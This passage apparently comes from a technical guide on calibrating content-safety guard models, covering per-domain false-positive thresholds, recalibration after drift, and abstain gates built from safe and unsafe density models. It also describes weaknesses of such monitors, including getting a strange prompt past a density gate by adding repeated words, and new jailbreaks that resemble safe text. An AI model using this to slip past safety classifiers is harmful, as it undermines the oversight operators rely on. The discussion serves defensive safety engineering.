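An operator who can put a price on each kind of error may prefer to turn the scores into probabilities and apply the cost formula. Let g be a guard model's raw number for "unsafe" minus its raw number for "safe". The two standard corrections are

temperature scaling: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Platt scaling: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·g + b)))

The operator fits T, or a and b, to labelled examples by choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. If T and a are positive, neither method changes the order of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

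Temperature scaling can make a guard's scores less confident, but it never moves a score across 0.5. The nurse's question had a gap of 1.27 and a score of 0.78. With T = 2, the score falls to 0.65, so the question is still flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift the scores. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the nurse's score becomes 0.41, and the question is no longer flagged. A guard that scores all medical text too high needs this shift.

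Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks to measure how much correction they need. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, but its error ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. Most of the predictions they examined from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. A model can also classify prompts accurately and still give unreliable probabilities. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with a calibration error of 34.9%.

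Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped more with chatbot replies, while contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's general lean towards one answer and corrects for it without a labelled validation set. This makes it useful for a new domain with no labels, but the operator can't use it to learn how the guard treats medical questions in particular.

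Fitting a curve doesn't guarantee any error rate, because the curve can fit well on average and still be wrong near the threshold, where there are few examples. The labelled sample also needs to have the same share of unsafe inputs as the domain, or Elkan's correction for the difference. Setting the threshold directly from the scores of safe inputs is a simpler and better-supported way to meet a promised false-positive rate.

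### The price of several domains

If an operator wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% in all three of medicine, finance and law, each threshold can have at most a 5%/3 chance of failing. The minimum then rises from 299 safe examples to 408 per domain, or 1,224 in total. For 50 domains, the minimum is 688 per domain, or 34,400 in total. Most of this increase comes from collecting a separate sample for each domain, since the stricter confidence level only about doubles the size of each sample even with 50 domains.

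*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for systems that act only on predictions judged reliable. The goal is to certify that at least 90% of the decisions in each group are correct. If the true figure is 95%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of being certified. With 50 groups, each needs 450. The number of examples grows far more when the true figure is close to the 90% target. At 91%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

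They then divided fixed calibration sets among more and more groups in four tasks, including deciding which online comments to block automatically. The table gives certified coverage, the share of all cases that the system can act on with a certificate. The first figure in each pair is for a single global group and the second is for the finest division.

| Task | Finest division | 80% correct | 90% correct |
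|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking comments | 5 groups | 100% → 91% | 97% → 85% |
| An AI agent's tool calls | 4 groups | 79% → 41% | 17% → 9% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 groups | 100% → 72% | 52% → 46% |
| Film recommendations | 18 groups | 65% → 47% | 32% → 4% |

The comment task is the closest to content safety, and it loses the least at the 80% target, probably because its classifier is the most accurate of the four. Dividing the data can also help at first. In the recommendation task with an 80% target, coverage rises from 65% to 79% with two or three groups because each group gets a threshold that suits it. Coverage falls only when the groups become small. Three professional domains may therefore reduce coverage less than one would expect from the number of extra guarantees. Each row comes from one trained model, so the pattern could differ with another model.

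An operator can save data by using one threshold for all domains and checking it in each. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) do this in *NormDetect* for detectors of machine-generated text, a different task from content safety. They set one threshold per detector on 3,000 human texts from eight kinds of writing, aiming for 0.1% false positives overall. They then tested it on about 1,000 more human texts of each kind, except reviews, which had 521. A detector passed if the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its false-positive rate was at most 1% for every kind of writing and overall.

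Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 21 of the 7,521 human texts overall, or 0.3%, but the bound on that rate exceeded 1% for poetry and for Reddit posts.

A detector can also fail the check because a section has few texts. In a section with 1,000 texts, a detector passes with four false positives and fails with five, but among the 521 reviews it fails with two. A detector called RADAR failed after flagging only two human texts in total, which must both have been reviews, while NormDetect passed after flagging eight. RADAR caught almost no machine text anyway, but a fine-tuned DeBERTa model also failed, with the same highest bound as RADAR, even though its recall was 83% compared with NormDetect's 56%. With a few hundred more human reviews, the DeBERTa model might have passed.

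### Merging, shrinking and falling back

When a domain has too few examples, the operator can merge it with another. Priye and colleagues tested how well these merges can be chosen. In simulations with known error rates, the best grouping gave 16 percentage points more certified coverage than making the groups equal in size. When error rates were estimated from data, the gain was only half a point, because the search picked groupings that looked good by chance. Using half of the planning data to propose groupings and the other half to choose among them raised the gain to 6 points. Compared with random groupings of equal size, however, the average advantage was 2 points and the median was zero.

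Effort may be better spent dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure unequally, with more of it going to groups that are close to passing. The overall guarantee still holds if the shares add up to no more than 5%. Priye and colleagues gained about 1 point of coverage this way with estimated error rates, and nearly 4 with known ones.

A merged group's threshold, like any pooled threshold, may not achieve the promised rate in each domain. Merging only related subjects reduces this problem but also lowers coverage. Forbidding merges between different scenarios reduced certified coverage by 17 to 25 points on requests to a digital assistant. Priye and colleagues recommend keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate. This may apply to medicine, finance and law, which often have their own regulators.

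The operator can also shrink each domain's threshold towards the average over all domains:

threshold used = w × domain threshold + (1 − w) × average threshold, where w = n/(n + m)

Here n is the number of examples from the domain. The constant m grows with the noise in thresholds set from small samples and shrinks as the true differences between domains increase. In the four invented domains from earlier, the thresholds for 5% false positives range from 1.145 to 2.645 and average 1.895, and m is about 11. With 30 medical examples, w is 0.73.

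Shrinking reduces the typical error across domains, but it moves the thresholds for unusual domains in the wrong direction. Even if the 30 examples gave exactly the right medical threshold, 2.645, shrinking would lower it to 2.44 and raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.4%. A shrunken threshold also has no guarantee until it passes a separate test.

In NormDetect, Cui and colleagues blend scores instead of thresholds, combining a general score with the output of a small classifier trained for each section. The blend has a recall of 55.5%, compared with 50.5% for the general score alone and 48.0% for the section classifiers alone. They choose the blending weight from a short list, keeping only values with at most 0.5% false positives in every fold of the training data. An operator with some labelled data in each domain could do the same with a content-safety detector.

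When no threshold passes, the operator needs a fallback. Messoudi and Mansar block every input, since they study systems with no human reviewer and consider letting something harmful through worse than blocking something safe. For a false-positive target, the same logic would mean flagging nothing, which is absurd. Where reviewers exist, sending them that domain's high-scoring inputs is more sensible until there are enough examples to set a threshold.

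### Inputs in the wrong domain, or in two

A separate threshold for each domain only helps if the system can identify an input's domain. Sometimes the product determines the domain, as with a hospital's drug-reference tool. A general assistant has to infer it from the text and will make mistakes. If it applies the general-use threshold of 1.645 to a tenth of safe medical prompts, it will flag 26% of that tenth, and the overall false-positive rate for medicine will rise from 5% to about 7%.

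The operator can allow for such mistakes by grouping calibration inputs by the domain the system assigns them. The "medical" calibration set then contains everything the system calls medical, including some misplaced legal questions. Priye and colleagues' method works this way and requires the sorting rule to be final before anyone draws the calibration sample. The guarantee covers only inputs sorted as medical, so it does not cover a nurse's medical question that the system sorts into another domain.

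The closest experiment, in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), sorts prompts by type of attack, not by field of use. It uses nine small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of malicious prompts and each with its own threshold. A router predicts which classifier best suits a prompt. Because the router can be wrong, the system averages that classifier's score with those of others picked at random.

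On five datasets that none of the classifiers had been trained on, averaging five random classifiers gave an F1 of 0.757 and a false-positive rate of 30.7%. Using the router with fewer classifiers gave an F1 of 0.772 and a false-positive rate of 28.8%. Routing helped a little, but the false-positive rate is still far too high for most products. Thresholds fitted to the training datasets probably contributed to this.

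The way the system averages scores across domains can bias the result. It subtracts each classifier's threshold from its score and adds 0.5, so that every threshold ends up at 0.5. A classifier with a threshold of 0.9 has adjusted scores from −0.4 to 0.6, so it can pull the average strongly towards "safe" but hardly at all towards "unsafe". A classifier with a threshold of 0.1 has the opposite bias. Converting each score to a calibrated probability before averaging would avoid this.

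Some inputs belong to two domains. A hospital administrator who asks how to describe a fatal overdose in an insurance claim is writing about both medicine and finance. If the system flags such a prompt only when its score exceeds both thresholds, it never flags a medical prompt that the medical threshold alone would let through. A limit on false positives therefore still holds in each domain, as long as the calibration sets included mixed prompts. If the system flags a prompt when its score exceeds either threshold, recall in each domain is at least as high as with that domain's threshold alone, but false positives rise. An operator who has promised both a false-positive rate and a level of recall needs to treat mixed prompts as a separate domain with its own examples.

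### Thresholds chosen by hand

Setting thresholds by judgment needs no data at all. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, published such a system in February 2026. It runs five detectors, for safety, confidence, limits of knowledge, context and repetition, and refuses to answer if any of them objects. The thresholds follow the formula

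threshold = base + α × (sensitivity of the domain) − β × (trust in the user)

The safety detector's base threshold is 0.8. It rises by 0.15 to 0.95 for medicine and by 0.12 to 0.92 for finance, and falls by 0.10 to 0.70 for creative writing. Sharma and colleagues describe the medical setting as stricter and the creative one as more lenient. None of these numbers comes from labelled examples or a target error rate, so an operator can't tell from 0.95 how many safe medical questions the system will refuse.

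Sharma and colleagues report that wrongful refusals fell from 15% to 2% in medicine and from 25% to 3% in creative writing, compared with a version that used a threshold of 0.6 in every domain. They summarize this as an 80–90% cut in over-refusal. They also report that recall across all tested domains rose from 80% to 98%.

These results are hard to reconcile with how the safety score works. The system refuses when the score is below the threshold, which makes sense only if a high score means "safe". But the score is an average of keyword, sentiment and pattern scores meant to detect toxicity, self-harm and jailbreaks, so a high score would more naturally mean "dangerous". If so, the published rule refuses harmless prompts and passes harmful ones.

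If a high score means "safe", then 0.95 is the stricter setting. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 can then only add refusals by the safety detector, so it can't explain why wrongful refusals fell. The same is true of creative writing, where the "lenient" threshold of 0.70 is still above 0.6. If a high score instead means "dangerous" and the system refuses above the threshold, raising it would reduce wrongful refusals, as reported. But then 0.95 would be the most lenient setting in the system, and the safety detector could not have contributed to the rise in recall.

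Other parts of the system may explain some of the improvement. The repetition detector refuses when its score is above its threshold, so raising that threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would reduce refusals. Sharma and colleagues don't break down the results by detector, so we can't check this. The test was also small, since the reported precision, recall and false positives imply fewer than 60 unsafe prompts. The 80–90% figure is poor evidence for hand-set domain thresholds.

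A hand-set threshold can still be a reasonable starting point for a new domain. Replacing it takes little data if the target is modest, since 59 safe examples with no flags show a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard that assigns each prompt one or more of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy category. Its developers calibrated a separate threshold for every label on held-out data, favouring recall in high-risk categories and fewer false positives in categories with many legitimate uses. These are categories of harm, so a nurse and a novelist asking about poison would face the same thresholds.

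False positives add up across harm categories much more than across domains, because each input belongs to one domain, or occasionally two, but is checked against the threshold for every harm. With 29 harm categories and a false-positive rate of 0.1% in each, up to 2.9% of safe inputs could receive at least one flag. Certifying a small enough rate for each category separately to keep the total within 1% would take about 8,700 safe examples. Setting the category thresholds first and then testing the combined decision takes as few as 299.

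### After conditions change

Every guarantee in this section applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the inputs change, using a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant, with a target of 90% correct decisions. When the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, only 75% of decisions made with the old thresholds were correct. Reweighting the calibration examples to match the new mixture raised this to 93.5%, but the system could then act on only 45.5% of requests.

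Reweighting works when only the mix of inputs has changed, which for a content-safety detector would mean a change in the share of unsafe inputs. If the same kind of input starts to produce different outcomes, the operator needs new labels. When Priye and colleagues turned 5% of the confident correct decisions into errors, new labels restored accuracy to 91% at 52% coverage, but when they turned 10% into errors, no threshold passed.

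Monitoring was slow to detect such changes. A monitor that labelled 5% of requests detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 requests in only 11.3% of cases, because 5% of 2,000 is 100 labels, and a change of that size adds only two or three errors among them. An operator should therefore recalibrate after a new version of the detector, a new group of users or a change in policy, without waiting for an alarm. Recalibrating on a regular schedule as well catches some of the other changes.

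Resetting thresholds more often raises the chance that at least one will miss its target. If each monthly threshold has a 5% chance of missing, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 46%. To be 95% confident that all twelve meet their targets, the operator needs at least 546 new safe examples per domain each month instead of 299.

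## How an abstain gate works with two density models

An operator can reset a threshold once someone has labelled enough of the new text, but the detector has to handle the first unfamiliar inputs before then. An abstain gate withholds the verdict on those inputs. It needs both log densities, not just the difference between them.

### Why the ratio misses unfamiliar text

Suppose a single number x describes each text. For safe text, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For unsafe text, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is again 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then

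log f_u(x) − log f_s(x) = x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

At x = 2 the text is ambiguous because it is equally probable under both models, so the log ratio is 0. At x = 12 the log ratio is 40. Even if only 1% of inputs are unsafe, Bayes' rule turns this into odds of more than 10^15 to 1 that the text is unsafe. But 12 is eight standard deviations above the unsafe mean, and fewer than one unsafe text in 100 trillion would be that far away. At x = −8 the log ratio is −40, which favors "safe" just as strongly, even though the text is eight standard deviations below the safe mean.

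Both log densities are extremely low at x = 12, but one is much lower than the other. Subtracting them keeps only the difference and loses the information that both are low. This is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which applies to telling safe text from unsafe text and doesn't cover text from a third source.

An operator could catch unfamiliar text in this example by distrusting extreme ratios, but only because one number describes each text. Suppose a second number, y, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. It cancels out of the ratio, so a text with x = 0 and y = 50 gets a ratio of −8, the same as an ordinary safe text.

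A classifier's confidence has the same weakness. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that any confidence cutoff disagrees with the best possible rule in some cases. This is because a classifier divides all its probability among the classes it knows. If a text is as likely to be safe as unsafe, the classifier's confidence is 50%, whether the chance that the text belongs to an unknown third class is 1% or 99%.

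### The full rule

The gate checks the larger of the two log densities before anything else:

```
safe   = log density of the text under the safe model
unsafe = log density of the text under the unsafe model
ratio  = unsafe − safe

if max(safe, unsafe) < gate:   abstain (unfamiliar)
else if low < ratio < high:    send to review (ambiguous)
else if ratio ≥ high:          flag
else:                          allow
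```

The band between "low" and "high" is optional. An operator who doesn't want it sets both values to the domain's threshold.

In the example, the gate of −4.24 corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations from the nearer mean. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies further out. The domain's threshold is 0.44, the best value when 1% of inputs are unsafe and a miss is 64 times as bad as a false positive. The band runs from −1.17 to 5.98. The table shows four inputs.

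| x | Safe log density | Unsafe log density | Ratio | Threshold alone | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −6 | allow | allow |
| 2 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0 | allow | review |
| 5 | −13.4 | −1.4 | 12 | flag | flag |
| 12 | −72.9 | −32.9 | 40 | flag | abstain |

The third input has a safe log density far below the gate, but that is no reason to abstain, because clearly unsafe text should be improbable under the safe model. A gate that required both densities to be high would cause abstention on the inputs that are easiest to classify.

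### How wide to make the ambiguous band

Chow's rule, which dates from the early work on classifiers that may decline to answer, sets the width of the band. It withholds a verdict when the expected cost of the best available verdict is higher than the cost of withholding it. Let q be the probability that a text is unsafe and R the cost of a review. Review is cheaper than either flagging or allowing when

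R / C_miss < q < 1 − R / C_FP

With p for the share of inputs that are unsafe, the limits on the log-likelihood ratio are

low = log(R / (C_miss − R)) + log((1 − p) / p)

high = log((C_FP − R) / R) + log((1 − p) / p)

Assigning a loss of 1 to a false positive, 64 to a miss and 0.2 to a review gives the band in the example. Reviewers would see 4.4% of safe text and 30% of unsafe text. The band is wide because the loss for a review is small compared with the loss for either error. It disappears once the loss for a review is about as large as the loss for a false positive.

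The formula assumes that reviewers are always right and that the ratio is accurate in the given domain. An operator who doesn't trust the ratio should instead choose the band by measuring errors on labelled examples.

### Gaussians on embeddings

A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. The simplest density model fits a Gaussian (a normal distribution in many dimensions) to the embeddings of each class.

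Let z be a text's embedding, μ_c the average embedding of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. If both classes share one covariance matrix, then

log f_c(z) = constant − d_c(z)² / 2, where d_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The quantity d_c is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. A gap of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where texts typically vary by 1, but as 0.5 where they vary by 10. The constant is the same for both classes, so the nearer class always has the larger log density. The gate then becomes a limit on the distance to the nearer class, the same rule that the guard model in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses.

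Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They note that a standard neural classifier's output has the same form as the probabilities from Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix. These probabilities depend only on ratios between densities, so one class's probability can be very high even for an input far from all the training data. In one test, a classifier for photographs of animals and vehicles had to reject pictures of house numbers while accepting 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs. Confidence alone rejected 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance rejected 55%. Adjusting the input images and combining distances from several layers of the network raised the distance method's rejection rate to 96%.

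Each class can instead have its own covariance matrix, as in *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors a chatbot's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. This is more realistic if unsafe text varies more than safe text, but the constant then differs between classes and the nearer class may no longer have the larger density. Separate matrices can also reverse the verdict on unfamiliar text. If the unsafe standard deviation in the one-number example were 3 instead of 1, the ratio at x = −8 would change from −40 to about +23. The detector would switch from rating the text almost certainly safe to rating it almost certainly unsafe, because eight standard deviations from the safe mean, the verdict depends mostly on the shape chosen for the models.

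A covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because for an embedding of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million separate entries, and most operators have far fewer labelled texts than that. *TrajGuard* therefore first reduces the number of dimensions, then shrinks the estimated matrix towards a simpler one.

### Language models as densities: LLaDA-Guard

A language model assigns a probability to a text, so it can serve as a density model without embeddings. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a guard built on a masked diffusion model, which is a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. The guard puts the label "unsafe" beside a prompt, hides some of the words and measures how well the model predicts them, then does the same with the label "safe". One model therefore supplies both densities, and the score is the difference between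 the two log-likelihoods.

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and the system hides six of them. If the log probabilities of the six add up to −15 with the label "unsafe", the estimate for the whole prompt is −15 × 40/6 = −100. If they add up to −15.6 with the label "safe", the estimate is −104. The score is the difference, −100 − (−104) = 4. By default, LLaDA-Guard averages over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label.

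The detector flags an input when its score is above 0. This threshold assumes that safe and unsafe inputs are equally common, as they were in the 40,000 training examples. On that assumption, an input with a score of 4 has a 98% chance of being unsafe. If only 1% of inputs are unsafe, the chance is about 36%. At that rate, if missing an unsafe input is as bad as flagging a safe one, the threshold should be 4.6, and the detector should let this input through.

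LLaDA-Guard is about as accurate as the best existing guards. Its average F1 over six benchmarks was 84.9%, compared with 84.8% for WildGuard and 82.8% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% against 92.7%, so its lower F1 probably reflects its default threshold. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 models tested, while Qwen3Guard's was 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

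Lek and colleagues also used the same trained model to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly. Comparing likelihoods gave an average F1 about 4 points higher across five benchmarks. This suggests that the two-density approach helps, but the test favours it because the model was trained for comparing likelihoods, not for direct verdicts.

LLaDA-Guard has no abstain gate, although it already computes the two likelihoods a gate would need. Its training also addresses the problem of text that is unlikely under both labels. The main part of the training objective rewards the model only for giving text a higher likelihood under the correct label than under the other, so both likelihoods could be very low. Lek and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards a high likelihood under the correct label. They didn't test whether low likelihood under both labels identifies unfamiliar text.

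Noise in the likelihood estimates could be an obstacle. Some hidden words are much harder to predict than others, so each estimate depends on which words the system happens to hide. Hiding the same words for both labels cancels much of this noise in the score, but the noise remains in the two separate likelihoods. A gate might therefore need more than the default three samples per label, which already require six evaluations of the model where a typical guard needs one.

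### Setting the gate threshold

An operator can set the gate with the same methods used to set a false-positive threshold, applied to the log densities of familiar text. The density models must not have trained on this text, since models tend to give their own training data unusually high densities. If the target is to withhold at most 1% of familiar text, 299 held-out examples are enough, and the cutoff is the lowest log density among them.

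This controls only how often the gate withholds a verdict it should have given. It doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the gate will catch, because that depends on what those inputs look like.

The operator should set a separate cutoff for each class. Suppose a calibration sample contains 10,000 texts, of which 100 are unsafe. A gate that withholds 1% of the whole sample could withhold all 100 unsafe texts and still meet its target. This is a real risk if unsafe text is more varied than safe text, because a model that spreads its probability more widely gives lower densities even to typical examples. With a cutoff for each class, the rule becomes

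abstain when log f_s(x) < g_s and log f_u(x) < g_u

Here g_s is the log density that 99% of held-out safe text exceeds under the safe model, and g_u is the same threshold for unsafe text under the unsafe model. The gate can withhold an unsafe text only if its log density under the unsafe model is below g_u, so it withholds at most 1% of familiar unsafe text. The same limit applies to safe text, using g_s and the safe model. However, the operator needs held-out examples of both classes, 299 of each for the 1% target at 95% confidence.

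Setting a separate gate for each domain is riskier. If an operator lowered the gate until it withheld only 1% of credit-derivatives contracts, the clause with log densities of −150 and −125 would pass, and the detector would flag it. The high rate of abstention on contracts was correct because neither model had been trained on contracts.

A domain should get its own gate only after both density models have been trained on text from that domain, or after labelled examples have shown that the ratio works there. Until then, the operator can keep the general gate and accept low coverage. This restriction doesn't apply to the flagging threshold, because resetting it for a new domain corrects a known shift in scores.

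### Text length

Log densities fall as texts get longer, so a gate on the raw values would withhold long texts and pass short ones. In an example from *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023), a model that assigns every token a probability of 95% gives a 16-token sequence a probability of 44% and a 24-token sequence a probability of 29%, although neither contains anything unusual.

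The usual way to correct for text length is to divide the log density by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is calculated from this average. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses perplexity because the raw probability proved highly sensitive to length.

Averaging per token removes the effect of length on the typical score, but scores still vary less among longer texts. Suppose familiar text averages −3 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for texts of 25 tokens. By the same square-root rule as for detectors of AI-written text, the standard deviation is 0.125 for texts of 400 tokens. To withhold 1% of familiar text, the operator would set the gate at −4.16 for the short texts and −3.29 for the long ones. An average of −3.7 is ordinary for a short question but very unusual for a long contract, so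 the operator needs separate gates for different lengths.

The narrowing also has a theoretical basis. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as text generated by a language model gets longer, its log perplexity approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is the surprise the model expects. The proof covers only text written by the same model, so the operator has to measure the spread for text written by people.

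### When foreign text looks probable

The gate works only when unfamiliar text gets a low density, which doesn't always happen. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that generative image models could not identify data like their training set from likelihoods alone. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data.

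Language models have a similar problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), a model trained to summarize one collection of news articles had lower perplexity on a different collection than on the one it was trained on. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* found that language models readily assign high probability to unfamiliar text if it is repetitive, because a repeated phrase becomes very predictable. Someone could get a strange prompt past a gate by adding a long run of repeated words.

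One possible answer is to abstain on text that is too probable as well as text that is too improbable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using a Gaussian in many dimensions. The density is highest at the mean, but there is so little volume near the mean that hardly any samples fall there. In 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, 99% of samples lie between 8.2 and 11.8 from the mean. A point at a distance of 5 has a much higher density than any typical sample, so a gate that abstains only on low densities would pass it, even though the model would almost never produce it.

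Their typicality test compares a text's negative log density with the average for the training data:

abstain when |−log f(x) − H| > ε, where H is the average of −log f over the training data

ε is set by repeatedly drawing samples from held-out data and measuring how far their averages are from H. With two density models, the operator would apply the test under each and abstain if the text is atypical under both.

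The test can't catch foreign data that has an ordinary density. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that the test's success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another. A content-safety gate of this kind would probably also withhold some harmless text, such as standard greetings, because that text is so predictable.

A different remedy compares the class models with a background model that has learned from much broader text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a general language model as the background and a copy of it, fine-tuned on familiar text, as the density model. A text counts as foreign if the general model gives it a much higher probability than the fine-tuned one. For a two-density detector, the equivalent rule is

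abstain when log b(x) − max(log f_s(x), log f_u(x)) > limit

where b is the background density. In the one-number example, let the background have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. The difference is then −0.3 at x = 2 and 29 at x = 12, so any limit between those values separates the ambiguous text from the unfamiliar one.

In one test, the familiar text was posts from internet newsgroups and the foreign text was sentences from film reviews. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so the foreign sentences nearly always scored as more familiar than the newsgroup posts. The ratio to the background model had an AUROC of 1.000. Text length probably explains much of the 0.008, since Zhang and colleagues used the raw likelihood and a single sentence is far shorter than a typical post. On full-length film reviews, likelihood alone reached 0.755. The gap between 0.008 and 1.000 therefore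 exaggerates the ratio's advantage over a gate that already corrects for length.

The ratio is less reliable when the foreign text is close to the familiar text. On a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, where the foreign requests were those outside the assistant's scope, the AUROC was about 0.92. Zhang and colleagues also found short questions too uninformative for the ratio, so they had the fine-tuned model write an answer and scored the question and answer together. A background model could also repeat the original fault of the two-density ratio, because the difference between log densities may mean very little when a text is unlike anything in the three models' training data, such as a message in an invented code.

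Density is also better at detecting some kinds of unfamiliarity than others. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* separates changes in background features, such as style or subject, from changes in the features that determine the label. Perplexity detected foreign text better than a classifier's confidence did in 11 of 12 dataset pairs with a background change. Confidence did better when the foreign text came from new classes in the same collection. On news articles, its AUROC was 79 out of 100, compared with 60 for perplexity. A gate may therefore detect a legal contract more easily than a new type of harmful request in the style of everyday chat.

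The gate may flag text that isn't difficult to classify. A classifier trained on film reviews was 94% accurate on both film and business reviews, yet perplexity separated the two almost perfectly. If the gate had abstained on the business reviews, nearly all the withheld verdicts would have been correct. On another pair of datasets, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90% to 68%, so abstaining would have been much more useful.

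### Unsafe text that fits neither model

People invent new scams and jailbreaks, and the resulting unsafe text may not resemble earlier kinds. If it also looks unlike safe text, the gate withholds it. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 inputs are unsafe, that a fifth of the unsafe ones are of a new kind that the gate withholds, and that the gate also withholds 1% of safe text. It would then withhold about 990 safe texts and 200 unsafe ones. An operator who lets withheld inputs through by default would be letting through a group that is about 17% unsafe, compared with 1% of all inputs.

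*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an example of unsafe text that doesn't fit the model of unsafe text. Its method, LatentBiopsy, finds the line along which a language model's internal activity varies most across 200 safe prompts. It then measures the angle between that line and the activity on each new prompt, and flags prompts whose angle is improbable under a Gaussian fitted to the safe prompts' angles. The method separated harmful prompts from ordinary safe ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964.

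In an appendix, Llorente-Saguer fitted the same kind of model to harmful prompts instead. New harmful prompts then scored as more anomalous than safe prompts at every layer of every model tested. The AUROC was about 0.95 with the score reversed, so it would have been about 0.05 without the reversal. A gate that relied on this model to recognize familiar unsafe text would have abstained on unsafe text more readily than on safe text. Llorente-Saguer concludes that harmful text is too diffuse to have a centre that carries over to new samples.

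The main text describes harmful prompts in almost the opposite way, as an extraordinarily compact group. Their angles to the safe line had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for safe prompts. But similar angles to one line don't show that the prompts are close together. The larger models' activity has 1,024 dimensions, and in a space of that size even random directions have angles to a fixed line with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians.

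The method may explain both findings. The reference line is the one along which the reference class varies most, so that class's angles tend to spread out while the other class's angles bunch together. With a safe reference, harmful prompts would therefore look compact. With a harmful reference, safe prompts would bunch together, and they would look more typical than the harmful prompts if they clustered near the middle of the harmful angles. No one has tested this explanation. If it is right, the results in the appendix reflect the use of a single angle more than the variety of unsafe text.

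The experiment is also narrow. It covers six versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer suspects that they share a narrow template. Real unsafe text is surely more varied, so a single Gaussian would fit it worse. A mixture of Gaussians or a class-conditional language model might do better.

Some researchers model only safe text and treat everything far from it as unsafe. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue for this because new attacks and types of harm keep appearing. On six language models, the Mahalanobis distance from safe text separated unsafe text from safe with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. A simple classifier also trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Leaving out the unsafe examples therefore makes detection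 much worse, at least on these benchmarks.

A safe-only detector would also flag the harmless derivatives contract, since it can't distinguish unfamiliar text from unsafe text. Chen and colleagues found that labeling about 1% of the data helps. They divide safe text into clusters, and unsafe inputs fall mostly into a few of these. The labels are therefore enough to adjust the scores in each cluster and bring performance close to the best possible. A two-density detector could similarly set a stricter gate in the clusters where unsafe text tends to appear.

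No gate can catch a new kind of unsafe text that looks like ordinary safe text. The letter to the confused grandmother, for example, would probably have a high density under the safe model and pass through.

### What the best possible rule looks like

The two-density gate checks for unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what a detector should do if it knew the true distributions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It should give a verdict when

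r(x) + μ · p_O(x) / p_I(x) < λ

Here r(x) is the expected loss of the best verdict if the input is familiar, p_O is the density of unfamiliar inputs and p_I is the density of familiar ones. The constants μ and λ depend on the operator's aims. If the operator can assign a loss to each outcome, λ is the loss from withholding a verdict on a familiar input, and μ grows with the share of inputs that are unfamiliar and with the harm from giving a verdict on them. The rule keeps the same form if the operator instead limits how many unfamiliar inputs get a verdict.

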